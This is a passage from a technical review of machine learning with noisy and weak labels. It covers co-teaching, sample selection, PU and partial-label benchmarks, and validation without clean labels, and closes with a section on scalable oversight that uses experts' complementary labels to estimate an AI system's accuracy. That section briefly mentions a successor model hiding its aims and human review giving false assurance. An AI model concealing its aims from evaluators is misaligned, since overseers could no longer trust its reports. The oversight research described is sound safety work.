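From the eleventh epoch, each list is as long as the average number of correct labels in a batch. Suppose the list from $g$ has 58 correct labels and 6 wrong ones. Training on this list lowers the loss of $f$ on the six wrongly labelled images, but this affects only the list that $f$ makes for $g$. To keep being selected, a wrong label has to get a low loss from both networks. Han and colleagues compare this to students who find more mistakes when they check each other's exam papers than when they check their own. They offer the argument as an intuition and leave the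 theory to future work.

### The 2018 experiments

Han and colleagues added two kinds of noise to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Symmetric noise changed 20% or 50% of the labels to a random other class. Pair-flip noise changed 45% of the labels in each class to one particular other class, as when people mix up two similar species. Pair-flip noise is harder because the correct label is only 10 percentage points more common than the most common wrong one, compared with about 44 points for 50% symmetric noise with ten classes.

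They trained a nine-layer network on each data set and gave co-teaching the true noise rate. The table shows their test accuracies in percent, averaged over the last ten epochs and five runs. Forward correction is the method of Patrini and colleagues with an estimated matrix. Decoupling, from 2017, also trains two networks, but only on images where their predictions differ, regardless of loss. MentorNet, from 2018, is tested in the version where one network selects its own low-loss images.

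| Noise | Data | Standard training | Forward correction | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-flip 45% | MNIST | 56.5 | 0.2 | 58.0 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| Pair-flip 45% | CIFAR-10 | 49.5 | 6.6 | 48.8 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| Pair-flip 45% | CIFAR-100 | 32.0 | 1.6 | 26.1 | 31.6 | 34.8 |
| Symmetric 50% | MNIST | 66.1 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| Symmetric 50% | CIFAR-10 | 48.9 | 59.8 | 51.5 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
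| Symmetric 50% | CIFAR-100 | 25.2 | 41.0 | 25.8 | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| Symmetric 20% | MNIST | 94.1 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Symmetric 20% | CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 84.6 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 44.5 | 52.1 | 54.2 |

Co-teaching did best in all six settings with heavy noise. With only 20% noise, forward correction beat it on every data set, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-100, and S-model did slightly better than it on MNIST. Under pair-flip noise, forward correction failed completely. Its 0.2% accuracy on MNIST is far below the 10% of random guessing, so the network had probably learned to separate the digits but gave them the wrong labels because the estimated matrix was wrong. Under heavy noise, Bootstrap and S-model were 19 to 31 points behind co-teaching, except on CIFAR-100 with pair-flip noise, where Bootstrap was less than 3 points behind and S-model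 13.

Compared with MentorNet, Co-teaching's second network improved accuracy by 14.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.8 on MNIST with pair-flip noise, but by only 1 to 3 points with 50% symmetric noise. Most of the improvement over standard training with symmetric noise therefore comes from selecting images by their loss, which a single network can also do.

Averaging accuracy over the last ten epochs also understates how well standard training can do. The network was much more accurate early on, before it memorized the wrong labels, so a hospital that stopped training at the right time would lose less accuracy. But the right time is hard to identify without clean labels.

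### How many examples to drop

The method needs to know the noise rate. Han and colleagues suggest estimating it from validation data if it is unknown. They also tested the effect of dropping a different share on MNIST, with these test accuracies:

| Share dropped, relative to the noise rate | Pair-flip 45% | Symmetric 50% | Symmetric 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 66.7 | 75.9 | 94.9 |
| Equal | 87.6 | 91.3 | 97.3 |
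| 1.25 times | 97.9 | 98.6 | 98.9 |
| 1.5 times | 69.5 | 79.4 | 99.4 |

Dropping a share of images equal to the true noise rate did not give the best accuracy in any of the noise settings tested. Under pair-flip noise with a true rate of 45%, dropping 56% of each batch instead of 45% raised accuracy by 10 points, and dropping 68% lowered it by 18. Dropping too few images leaves wrong labels among those selected for training, and dropping too many leaves little to learn from. How quickly the share of images kept falls during training mattered much less. Under pair-flip noise, accuracy stayed between 87% and 89% for eight of the nine schedules.

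*Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed schedule with one found by automatic search. Its schedules keep the whole batch at first, keep less of it as the network begins to memorize, and may keep more again later so that the network can go on learning. The search trains networks under many candidate schedules and moves towards those that do best. With a small network on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy at any epoch rose from 47.1% to 50.8% under 50% symmetric noise and from 44.9% to 47.6% under pair-flip noise. The schedules it found drop more images than there are wrong labels, which fits the results on MNIST. Yao and colleagues argue that a wrong label with a high loss does disproportionate damage because its gradient is large, so dropping it is worth losing some correct labels. However, the search evaluates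 each schedule on a clean validation set, which the hospital lacks.

### Keeping the networks apart and using the rejected images

As training continues, the two networks become more alike, and co-teaching turns into one network selecting its own data. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, measured this convergence on MNIST and proposed Co-teaching+ to prevent it. Before selecting images, Co-teaching+ discards every image on which the two networks predict the same class. If they disagree on 40 of the 128 images and the share kept is one half, each network lists 20 of those 40 for the other. When the noise rate is only a guess, a second schedule keeps slowly shrinking the lists after the tenth epoch.

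On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Co-teaching+ raised accuracy from Co-teaching's 37.1% to 41.2% with 50% symmetric noise, and from 45.6% to 47.7% with 20%. With pair-flip noise, it scored 26.5%, compared with 27.4% for Co-teaching and 26.1% for standard training, so neither method helped much. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the images replaced by ones that belong to none of its classes, the two methods were within a point of each other. On most data sets, Co-teaching+ also needs a warm-up with Co-teaching or a similar method, which took half of the 200 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet.

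In 2020, Wei and colleagues took the opposite approach with JoCoR, which *From Noisy Labels to Intrinsic Structure* (2025) describes as adding a term that keeps the two networks' predictions consistent. An extension from the same year trains three networks, with each pair selecting images for the third. Keeping the networks different can therefore improve co-teaching, but it is probably not required for good selection.

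All of these methods throw away the rejected images, although only their labels are suspect. DivideMix, which Li, Socher and Hoi published in 2020, keeps these images as unlabelled data. It fits two bell curves to the losses of the training images and treats the images that probably belong to the curve with the lower average loss as correctly labelled, so it doesn't need a preset noise rate. It then trains on all the images with a semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled data together.

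Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, tested how useful the rejected images are. With half of the labels wrong, their selection method reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 69.6% on CIFAR-100 by training on the kept images alone. Adding the rejected images as unlabelled data raised this to 95.8% and 75.6%, compared with 94.6% and 74.6% for DivideMix.

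*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2020) describes another alternative, which trains on all images instead of selecting some. The method penalizes the network for moving away from its early predictions, made before it memorized the wrong labels.

### Correct labels that look wrong

A high loss can also mean that an image is hard to classify. Liu and colleagues point out that co-teaching tends to select the easier examples. It would therefore drop some correctly labelled X-rays of faint pneumonia, which the hospital most needs for training. *Late Stopping* (2023) addresses this problem by selecting images according to when the network first learns their labels, instead of their loss at one moment. The 2025 work on confidence tracking follows how the network's confidence in each label changes over time.

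Rare classes are at even greater risk. Li and Wang tested co-teaching on ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes, where the most common class has 54 times as many images as the rarest. They changed 40% of the labels to similar-looking diseases and trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, the pretrained image model from the previous section. Co-teaching classified 68.1% of the test images correctly, but it recognized no cases in three of the eight classes. One of these was squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer for which ordinary training found 53% of cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of cases found in each class, was 53.6% for ordinary training and 35.1% for co-teaching. Results were similar with two other pretrained models.

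The three classes make up less than a tenth of the images, so a method that drops 40% of every batch can drop all of them. A network learns rare classes late because it sees few examples of them. Their losses are therefore still high when the lists begin to shrink, and the networks cannot learn from images that are off the lists. The exchange does not help, because both networks learn the common classes first. On a much more balanced and equally noisy set of blood-cell images, co-teaching reached a balanced accuracy of 94.1%, against 82.3% for ordinary training, so similar-looking errors alone did not cause the failure.

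Symmetric noise did not produce the same collapse on the skin images. With 40% of the labels wrong, co-teaching scored 50.5% against 45.4% for ordinary training. Li and Wang added all the noise artificially, so their experiments do not show how often the collapse would occur with doctors' real mistakes.

### Wrong labels that look correct

Small-loss selection also fails when an error is easy to learn. Suppose the reader labels 90% of images with a certain kind of faint pneumonia as healthy. A network that has learned this pattern assigns these images a 0.9 probability of being healthy. The wrong labels then have a loss of 0.11 and the few correct ones a loss of 2.30, so selection would remove the correct labels and keep the wrong ones. A second network would learn the same pattern and make the same selection.

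Yuan and colleagues looked for such errors in CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of its labels with noise that depended on the image. They sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images by how early a network learned their wrong labels and divided them into five groups of 4,000. Then they trained new networks on the 30,000 correctly labelled images plus one of the groups. All five training sets had the same share of wrong labels, about 12%, but the group that the first network had learned earliest reduced accuracy most. One early error was an image of an aeroplane in front of a large area of sea, labelled "ship". In a related test, 54% of the early errors were closer in the network's internal representation to the centre of the wrong class than to that of the true one, compared with 5% of the others.

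Their remedy, called Early Cutting, rechecks the early selection using the network from later in training. It removes an image if the later network confidently predicts a class other than the label and small changes to the image barely affect the loss. Under image-dependent noise, this removed 300 additional images from the selection, 91% of them mislabelled, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%. Yuan and colleagues warn that the check could also remove correctly labelled examples of rare classes, since the later network may not distinguish them from mislabelled ones.

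### Selection in 2025 and 2026

Yuan and colleagues also reran the original co-teaching with the larger ResNet networks. With 40% symmetric noise, it scored 82.3% on CIFAR-10, no better than ordinary training (82.6%), but it still did better on CIFAR-100 (58.7% against 51.8%). Early Cutting, which runs several rounds of selection, reached 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 72.8% on CIFAR-100. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, Early Cutting scored 87.4%, well below the 95.7% that Zhu and colleagues got from a plain linear classifier on DINOv2. For photographs of everyday objects, a good pretrained model can therefore improve accuracy more than careful selection does.

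*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) reports that researchers still widely use the small-loss criterion. Some other methods instead check whether an image's label fits those of similar images. Many of these methods need to evaluate the whole training set before every epoch, which takes a lot of computation for large data sets.

However, pretrained features do not always make noise harmless. In Li and Wang's skin experiment, the balanced accuracy of a linear classifier on DINOv2 fell from 62.2% without added noise to 40.9% with 40% symmetric noise. Rare classes probably explain much of the drop. The collection has 12,875 ordinary moles and 239 dermatofibromas, a benign skin growth. If 40% of the moles get random wrong labels, about 740 are labelled as dermatofibromas, while only about 140 real dermatofibromas keep their label.

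Li and Wang conclude that small-loss selection fundamentally fails on such frozen features, because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap by 53% to 61%. Their measurements are less clear-cut. Under 40% symmetric noise, 95% of the labels were correct when they kept only the 39% of images with the lowest loss. A rule that keeps images whose label matches the classifier's prediction got 82% correct with the same number of images. When the noise mixed up similar diseases, the two rules were nearly equal, at 82% and 79%. When loss ranking had to keep about 60% of the images, as co-teaching would at this noise rate, only 68% of the labels were correct, compared with 60% for a random choice.

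They used the prediction rule to train three classifiers, each on the images that the previous one had approved. At 40% noise, when the errors mixed up similar diseases, this gave a balanced accuracy of 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for early-learning regularization. With symmetric noise, early-learning regularization did better, at 55.6% compared with 51.9%. A hospital that does not know what kind of mistakes its readers make therefore cannot tell from these results which method to use.

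## Choosing and testing a model without clean labels

A hospital that cannot tell which method suits its readers' mistakes could train a classifier with each method and keep the best one. It would also have to choose each method's hyperparameters, such as the size of the training steps, and decide when to stop training. Engineers usually make these choices by comparing the candidates on a validation set, a group of clean-labelled examples kept out of training, but the hospital has no clean labels to put in one.

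Researchers on weak supervision have often relied on clean validation labels anyway. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* that most partial-label methods were tuned on such labels, and that many papers probably also used them to decide when to stop training. A companion study, *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), found that many validation sets contained labeled negatives, which PU learning is supposed to do without. Niu and Sugiyama co-wrote both papers, so the group is partly criticizing its own field.

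Clean labels can also be used for training. In a pilot experiment, Wang and colleagues either tuned each partial-label method on a clean validation set or kept its default settings and added the same clean examples to the training data. For many methods that need little tuning, the clean labels helped more in training than in tuning.

### Scores from weak labels alone

The risk formulas from the earlier sections can also score a finished classifier, because the risk under the zero-one loss is the error rate. For PU data, let $t$ be the share of held-out confirmed cases that the classifier flags and $u$ the share of the held-out pool that it calls healthy. Then, on average,

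$$\text{accuracy} = 2\pi t + u - \pi.$$

Wang and colleagues call the first two terms the proxy accuracy. The last term is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't affect the choice. With a prior of 0.4, the formula gives the classifier that flags 90% of the confirmed cases and 42% of the pool $0.72 + 0.58 - 0.40 = 0.90$, which is its true accuracy.

However, with 100 confirmed cases and 1,000 pool images held out, the score's standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if all 1,100 images had clean labels. About 110 images with clean labels would give the same precision as this held-out set.

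Their other criterion, the proxy AUC, treats the pool as if it were all negative and computes the probability that a confirmed case scores higher than a random pool image. The true ROC-AUC is $(\text{proxy} - \pi/2)/(1-\pi)$, so the proxy puts classifiers in the same order as the true ROC-AUC even if the prior $\pi$ is unknown. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier that ranks patients well but flags none of them can still have the highest proxy AUC.

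For complementary labels, the estimated error rate is $K-1$ times the share of images on which the classifier predicts the ruled-out class. With ten classes, 5,000 held-out images and a classifier that is wrong 65% of the time, the standard error is 3.3 points, compared with 0.7 for clean labels. *CLImage* tested how this imprecision affects the choice among five learning rates. It also tried a smoother score, which measures how well the classifier's probabilities, passed through the transition matrix, predict the labels that annotators gave. Neither score was clearly better. Choosing with clean labels usually gave a more accurate model, beating the better of the two weak scores by up to about 5 points. For the 2017 method of Ishida and colleagues on ten-class photographs, choosing by the estimated error rate led to 24.8% accuracy, the smoother score to 31.5% and clean labels to 32.2%.

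Partial labels allow a simpler check, the covering rate, which is the share of held-out images whose predicted class is among the candidates. If every wrong class has the same chance $q$ of being a candidate, a classifier with accuracy $A$ has an expected covering rate of $A + (1-A)q$, so the most accurate classifier also has the highest expected rate. With $q = 0.5$ and 80% accuracy, the expected rate is 90%. But if photographs of cats always have the candidates cat and lynx, a classifier that calls every cat a lynx has the same covering rate on them as one that labels them correctly.

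Wang and colleagues also propose an approximated accuracy, which gives partial credit. If the candidate labels are cat and lynx, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the prediction "lynx" scores $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. This works for a wider range of partial labels, including some that depend on the image, but it requires the network's probabilities to be accurate. An overconfident network scores nearly 1 whenever its prediction is among the candidates, so the approximated accuracy is close to the covering rate.

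All these scores depend on the same assumptions as the training methods. In the archive where doctors confirmed only the obvious pneumonias, which were half of all pneumonias, a classifier that flags only those has an estimated accuracy of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.8 - 0.4 = 1.2$, or 120%. A perfect classifier scores 100%, so the worse classifier would be chosen. More validation data from the same archive would only make that wrong choice more certain.

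### PLENCH and PLCIFAR10

Wang and colleagues built their criteria into PLENCH, a benchmark of 27 algorithms on eleven real data sets. They wanted to settle disagreements such as one between two papers that tested the same methods on two collections of faces, where the candidate labels were names from sources such as news captions. The papers used identical implementations, networks and data but ranked the methods differently. Wang and colleagues suspect that small differences in data splits, preprocessing and settings were the cause.

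Nine of the data sets are tables. The other two come from PLCIFAR10, for which workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Ten people saw each photograph and could name as many classes as they thought possible. They produced 502,190 candidate sets with 712,109 labels, an average of 1.4 per set, so more than half of the sets contain a single class.

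One version of the data, Aggregate, labels each photograph with every class that any of the ten people named. The other, Vaguest, uses the largest set that any one person named, which often leaves out the true class. In both versions, some wrong classes are more likely than others to enter the sets, whereas most simulations assume they are equally likely.

For each method, the researchers drew 20 random combinations of settings, trained for 60,000 steps with each, and saved the network every 1,000 steps. This gave 1,200 networks for the criterion to be applied to for each split of the data. The table shows the test accuracies, in percent, of the networks chosen by the covering rate for two standard architectures, ResNet and DenseNet.

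| Method | Aggregate, ResNet | Aggregate, DenseNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN, the progressive method of Lv and colleagues (2020) | 86.0 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 72.7 |
| ABLE (2022) | 85.9 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 71.7 |
| DIRK (2024) | 85.9 | 77.7 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| PiCO+ (2024), designed for missing true labels | 60.1 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 62.5 |
| Matrix method of Yu and colleagues | 81.2 | 78.7 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
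| Ishida and colleagues, 2017 | 71.5 | 65.6 | 64.5 | 60.0 |
| Ishida and colleagues, 2018, with reversed steps | 37.8 | 37.2 | 33.9 | 35.6 |

ABLE and DIRK add elaborate techniques for learning better image features, and they take more time and memory. On the Aggregate labels with ResNet, they did no better than the simple method from 2020. On the Vaguest labels with ResNet, DIRK beat every other method in the benchmark by at least four points, but it fell behind PRODEN when the researchers switched to DenseNet. A paper that reported only one of these settings could have supported almost any ranking of the three. PiCO+ was designed for labels that omit the true class, but it was far behind on them.

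The methods for complementary labels are applied here by treating every class outside the candidate set as ruled out. In 2018, Ishida and colleagues' newer method beat their older one on all four image sets, where one wrong class per image was ruled out at random, but here the newer method trails the older one by more than 20 points in every column. Its formula assumes that annotators are equally likely to rule out any wrong class, which does not hold for the human-labeled sets.

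The covering rate was a good substitute for clean labels on the Aggregate version, where PRODEN lost only 0.1 points compared with using true labels to choose the best moment. On Vaguest, PRODEN lost 2 points and most other methods lost less than 3. The approximated accuracy was less reliable. For one loss proposed by Feng and colleagues, selecting by approximated accuracy gave networks with 10% accuracy, which is chance level, while selecting by covering rate gave networks with 61%.

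### Positives missing from the pool

The PU benchmark of Wang and colleagues compares 17 algorithms on two sets of photographs, handwritten digits and letters. Its main finding concerns how researchers make the data. The usual PU formula assumes the two-sample setting, in which the pool is a random sample of the whole population and the confirmed cases come from a separate sample. Most experiments use the one-sample setting, in which doctors confirm some of the sick patients in a single group and the pool is the remaining patients.

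Take 1,000 patients, half of them sick, and let the doctors confirm 40% of the sick. The 200 confirmed cases leave the pool, which now holds 300 sick people among 800, or 37.5%. In general, if doctors confirm a share $c$ of the positives, the share left in the pool is

$$\bar\pi = \frac{(1-c)\,\pi}{1-c\pi}.$$

A formula that still assumes that 50% of the remaining pool is sick subtracts too much. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so its true error rate is 10%. It flags $0.375 \times 0.9 + 0.625 \times 0.1 = 40\%$ of the remaining pool, and the formula gives an estimated error rate of $0.05 - 0.45 + 0.40 = 0$.

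With a prior of exactly one half, this bias stretches the estimates without changing their order under the zero-one loss, so the harm comes from how training reacts to them. The negative part of the risk is $0.40 - 0.45 = -0.05$. The non-negative method of Kiryo and colleagues treats a value below zero as overfitting and takes a reversed step, which pushes the network to flag more of the pool, although nothing was wrong with the classifier. The results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The non-negative method found 91% of the positives, but only 77% of the images it flagged were positive. After the researchers removed the bias, it found 88% of the positives, and 84% of the images it flagged were positive.

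They fix this by putting the confirmed cases back into the pool when computing its loss, which restores the population's proportions. The table shows percent accuracy on one division of CIFAR-10 into positives and negatives, with a column for each score used to choose the network.

| Method | Proxy accuracy | Proxy AUC | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased estimator | 80.2 | 76.1 | 82.0 |
| Unbiased estimator, positives put back | 85.9 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
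| Non-negative estimator | 82.0 | 75.6 | 82.4 |
| Non-negative estimator, positives put back | 85.5 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| Dist-PU (2022) | 81.6 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| Dist-PU, positives put back | 87.1 | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| VPU (2020) | 84.9 | 65.7 | 85.8 |
| Holistic-PU (2023) | 50.2 | 50.0 | 81.8 |

Without the remedy, accuracy fell as the researchers labelled more positives, because each label took another positive out of the pool. With it, the oldest method in the table came within about a point of the best. On a harder division of the same photographs, the remedy raised the unbiased estimator's accuracy from 66.2% to 77.2%, but Dist-PU lost about a point there and more than three on one division of the other photographs.

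The remedy also clarifies the rerun by Xie and colleagues, in which the unbiased estimator usually beat the non-negative one. They had taken the labelled positives out of the pool, which hurts both estimators. With the positives back in, the two were within two points on all four photograph tasks when proxy accuracy chose the network. The benchmark saves each network every 100 steps and keeps the best version, so it can choose one from before the unbiased estimator overfits. This probably prevents some of the overfitting that the correction at zero was meant to prevent.

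A hidden clean validation set can make a large difference to a method's results. Holistic-PU scored 81.8% when true labels were used to choose the network, but proxy accuracy chose networks that labeled nearly every image positive. For every other method on this division, using proxy accuracy lowered the score by less than 3 points. Proxy AUC can also choose a poor classifier, as it did for VPU, where the chosen network ranked images very well but flagged only a third of the positives. According to Wang and colleagues, PU-Bench, another benchmark from 2026, still assumes true validation labels.

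### Labels from people and labels from a program

Most experiments in the earlier sections started with clean data and used a program to hide or change the labels. *CLImage* measured how complementary labels chosen by people differ from those generated by a program. Workers on the same crowdsourcing site saw a photograph with four randomly chosen classes and picked one that was wrong. Three people labelled each photograph, for three cents per ten photographs.

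Annotators mistakenly named the true class 3.9% of the time for ten-class CIFAR and 2.8% for a twenty-class version, and 5.2% and 3.2% of the time for two similar datasets from another collection. With ten classes, an annotator who picks at random is wrong only 10% of the time, so the annotators of ten-class CIFAR made about 61% fewer errors than chance. When people are instead asked to name the correct class, as in the re-annotated CIFAR-10N, *CLImage* puts the reduction at 80%, which corresponds to about 18% wrong labels.

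With a rate of 3.9%, even a perfect classifier has an estimated error rate of 35% under the validation score above. If the label errors fall evenly on all classes, a real difference of 10 points between two classifiers shrinks to about 6 on average, while the sampling noise does not shrink.

People also preferred certain answers. They said "not an airplane" and "not an automobile" especially often, mostly about animals, and tended to rule out animal classes when the photograph showed a vehicle. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) still describes the imbalance as low, with a ratio of about 1.56, and finds people's choices somewhat more evenly spread than those of models that annotate images. Giving people four randomly chosen options presumably helped keep the imbalance low.

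The next table compares accuracy (%) after training on one label per image, either simulated (uniform and error-free) or human. The same network trained on clean labels reached 82.8% for ten classes and 63.8% for twenty.

| Method | Ten classes, simulated | Ten classes, human | Twenty classes, simulated | Twenty classes, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method, uniform matrix | 64.2 | 34.8 | 21.5 | 8.0 |
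| Matrix method, actual matrix | 61.3 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 20.3 |
| Ishida and colleagues, 2018, uniform matrix | 50.2 | 34.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| Ishida and colleagues, 2017 | 37.8 | 32.2 | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| Loss meant to tolerate wrong labels | 59.4 | 20.2 | 18.2 | 5.4 |

An error rate of 4% thus goes with a loss of nearly 30 points for the best simulated result. Knowing the actual matrix, whose diagonal contains the errors, recovered almost all of the lost accuracy with twenty classes but only about 3 points with ten. Computing that matrix requires clean labels. The researchers also used clean labels to choose the settings and stopping points behind these accuracies, so a user without any would do somewhat worse.

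To test whether the individual photograph mattered, the researchers drew new labels at random from the human matrix, which keeps the class-wide habits and errors but removes any link to the image. Accuracy hardly changed, and for most methods it was slightly lower than with the original human labels. By contrast, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), which introduced CIFAR-10N and its 100-class counterpart, used statistical tests to show that people's errors in ordinary labels depend on the image and differ substantially from noise that depends only on the class. People confuse images with similar features, and some photographs in the 100-class set contain objects of several classes. The paper consistently found a large performance gap between human and simulated noise, and networks memorized the two differently. The two studies' results may differ because of their protocols, as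 a random list of four classes leaves the photograph less influence on the answer.

Simulated noise can be harder to handle than human labeling errors. With about 40% of the labels wrong in each case, Early Cutting, the selection method of Yuan and colleagues, did better on human labels than under simulated noise that depended on the image, but worse than under simulated symmetric noise.

### What is left of the earlier claims

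The derivations are still valid. The estimators are unbiased when their assumptions hold, and the one-sample problem arose because experimenters violated an explicit assumption of the PU formula. The benchmarks also show that PU and partial-label methods rarely need a hidden clean validation set to work. Selecting a model with weak labels usually lowers performance by a few points.

Claims that a new method beats older ones are less well supported. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama repeated in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (August 2026) that uneven experiments had led researchers to underestimate earlier and simpler algorithms. In both benchmarks, no algorithm performed best in every setting. Both used small data sets and networks trained from scratch, so they don't show whether the differences would persist with a large pretrained model. On photographs from ten classes, each labelled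 with one class it does not belong to, the advantage of Ishida and colleagues' 2018 method over their 2017 method shrinks from about 12 points with simulated labels to about 3 with human labels. The 2017 method does better with human labels on twenty classes and with candidate sets from human annotators.

The team has not done a comparable check of the evidence for co-teaching and the other methods for wrong labels. Wang and colleagues list evaluating other kinds of weak supervision as future work. Han and colleagues avoided choosing a favourable stopping point, but they gave co-teaching the true noise rate.

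The advice to use clean labels for training seems right for a researcher who trusts the assumption about the labels. A hospital that doubts it would do better to use its first hundred clean labels for testing. In the archive with only obvious cases confirmed, the proxy accuracy was higher for the classifier that misses every faint pneumonia than for the perfect one. On 100 clean-labelled X-rays from randomly chosen patients, that classifier would get about 20 wrong and the perfect one none.

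## Evaluating AI systems from experts' partial answers

The hospital can buy a hundred clean labels for testing because an experienced radiologist can usually read a chest X-ray. But some of the work people now give to language models spans several fields, and no single person can tell whether the result is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using complementary labels to measure an AI system's accuracy on such work. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and applies the team's weak-supervision theory to scalable oversight.

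### Scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2016. They were mainly concerned with cost, and wanted systems to learn good behaviour even if people could check only a few of their actions. As models improved, the concern became that people may misjudge a difficult answer however long they look at it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the name "amplified oversight", because "scalable" could also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

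The main proposals use AI to help the human judge. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Task decomposition splits a job into pieces that a person can check. OpenAI researchers used it in 2021 to summarize books, with people judging summaries of short passages and then summaries of those summaries. In AI feedback, a model either does the rating itself, following principles that people wrote, or points out flaws to a human rater.

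Results so far are mixed. Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT found flaws better than individual people did, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also report that debate has helped only when the debaters know something the judge does not. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which human judges with extra assistance did no better overall than judges who only consulted the model under evaluation. *READY or Not* (2026), on the use of AI agents in companies, warns that mandatory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot do the checking. Sudhir et al. (2025) write in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that scalable oversight research lacks a systematic way to compare its protocols.

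*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) criticizes the assumption in most of these protocols that one person can judge each piece of a task correctly. Some pieces remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether its successor is hiding its aims. Yin and colleagues also start from the limits of a single judge, but they keep the task whole and divide the judging among specialists.

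### Asking one specialist about one option

Yin and colleagues argue that human experts specialize more narrowly as tasks get harder. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient with a strange set of symptoms but still be sure that the heart is not the cause. The protocol turns this kind of partial knowledge into complementary labels.

The method needs questions with $K$ possible answers and a specialist for each answer. For example, a diagnosis question might have four options, one each from cardiology, oncology, neurology and infectious disease. A computer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the answer is the option in their field. This is the team's random yes-or-no questionnaire from 2017 with specialists in place of volunteers. A "yes" gives a clean label, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which rules out that option. As long as the specialists answer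 correctly, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. The 2017 questionnaire was meant to save annotators time, but this version is needed because nobody could name the right answer to every question.

The AI system answers the same questions. Let $A$ be its accuracy and $q$ the share of questions on which it avoids the excluded option. As in the team's 2018 risk formula, only wrong answers can match the excluded option, and they do so one time in $K-1$. Therefore

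$$1 - q = \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2).$$

The share observed in a sample averages out to the true $q$ and the formula is linear, so the estimate of $A$ is unbiased.

A system with 80% accuracy on four-option questions avoids the excluded option 93.3% of the time, and $3 \times 0.933 - 2$ recovers the accuracy of 0.8.

The price is precision. With $n$ clean labels, the variance of the estimated accuracy is $A(1-A)/n$. With $n$ complementary labels, it is $(A+K-2)(1-A)/n$. To reach the same precision, an evaluator needs $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many complementary labels as clean ones:

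| Options | True accuracy | Share of questions on which the system avoids the excluded option | Complementary labels needed per clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 93.3% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 40% | 80.0% | 6 |
| 16 | 80% | 98.7% | 18.5 |
| 16 | 20% | 94.7% | 71 |

With 16 options, even a system that is always wrong avoids the option the expert ruled out 93.3% of the time. Accuracies $A$ from 0% to 100% therefore correspond to values of $q$ from only 93.3% to 100%, so a small sampling error in $q$ becomes a large one in $A$. The number of partial labels needed to match the precision of one ordinary label falls as the system improves, which helps when evaluating systems that outperform experts, but it never falls below $K-1$.

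### Combining "yes" and "no"

The protocol produces both kinds of label, and Yin and colleagues give two ways to combine them. Suppose 400 four-option questions yield 100 clean labels and 300 complementary ones. The system answers 84 of the questions with clean labels correctly and avoids the excluded option on 276 of those with complementary labels. Its estimated accuracy is 84% from the clean labels, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, and 76% from the complementary labels, with a standard error of 4.7.

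The inverse-variance estimator averages the two figures, with more weight on the more precise one. Here the weights are 62% and 38%, and the result is 81.0% with a standard error of 2.9. The maximum-likelihood estimator finds the accuracy that makes both counts most probable by solving a quadratic equation, which gives 80.3%. The two estimates get closer as the samples grow.

In practice, the weights come from the same answers as the estimates, so the weighted average is no longer exactly unbiased, though it is still consistent. Yin and colleagues also prove two bounds on the error for finite samples. Like most such bounds, they are loose. With 300 complementary labels and four options, the simpler one guarantees only that the estimate is within 24 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence.

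### Tests on benchmarks

Yin and colleagues first tried the estimators on four question sets with known answers. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects and has ten options per question. MedQA comes from American medical licensing exams and GPQA covers graduate-level science, both with four options. MATH consists of competition problems, which they used in a five-option version. They tested GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, on the first three sets and GPT-4.1-nano on MATH, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

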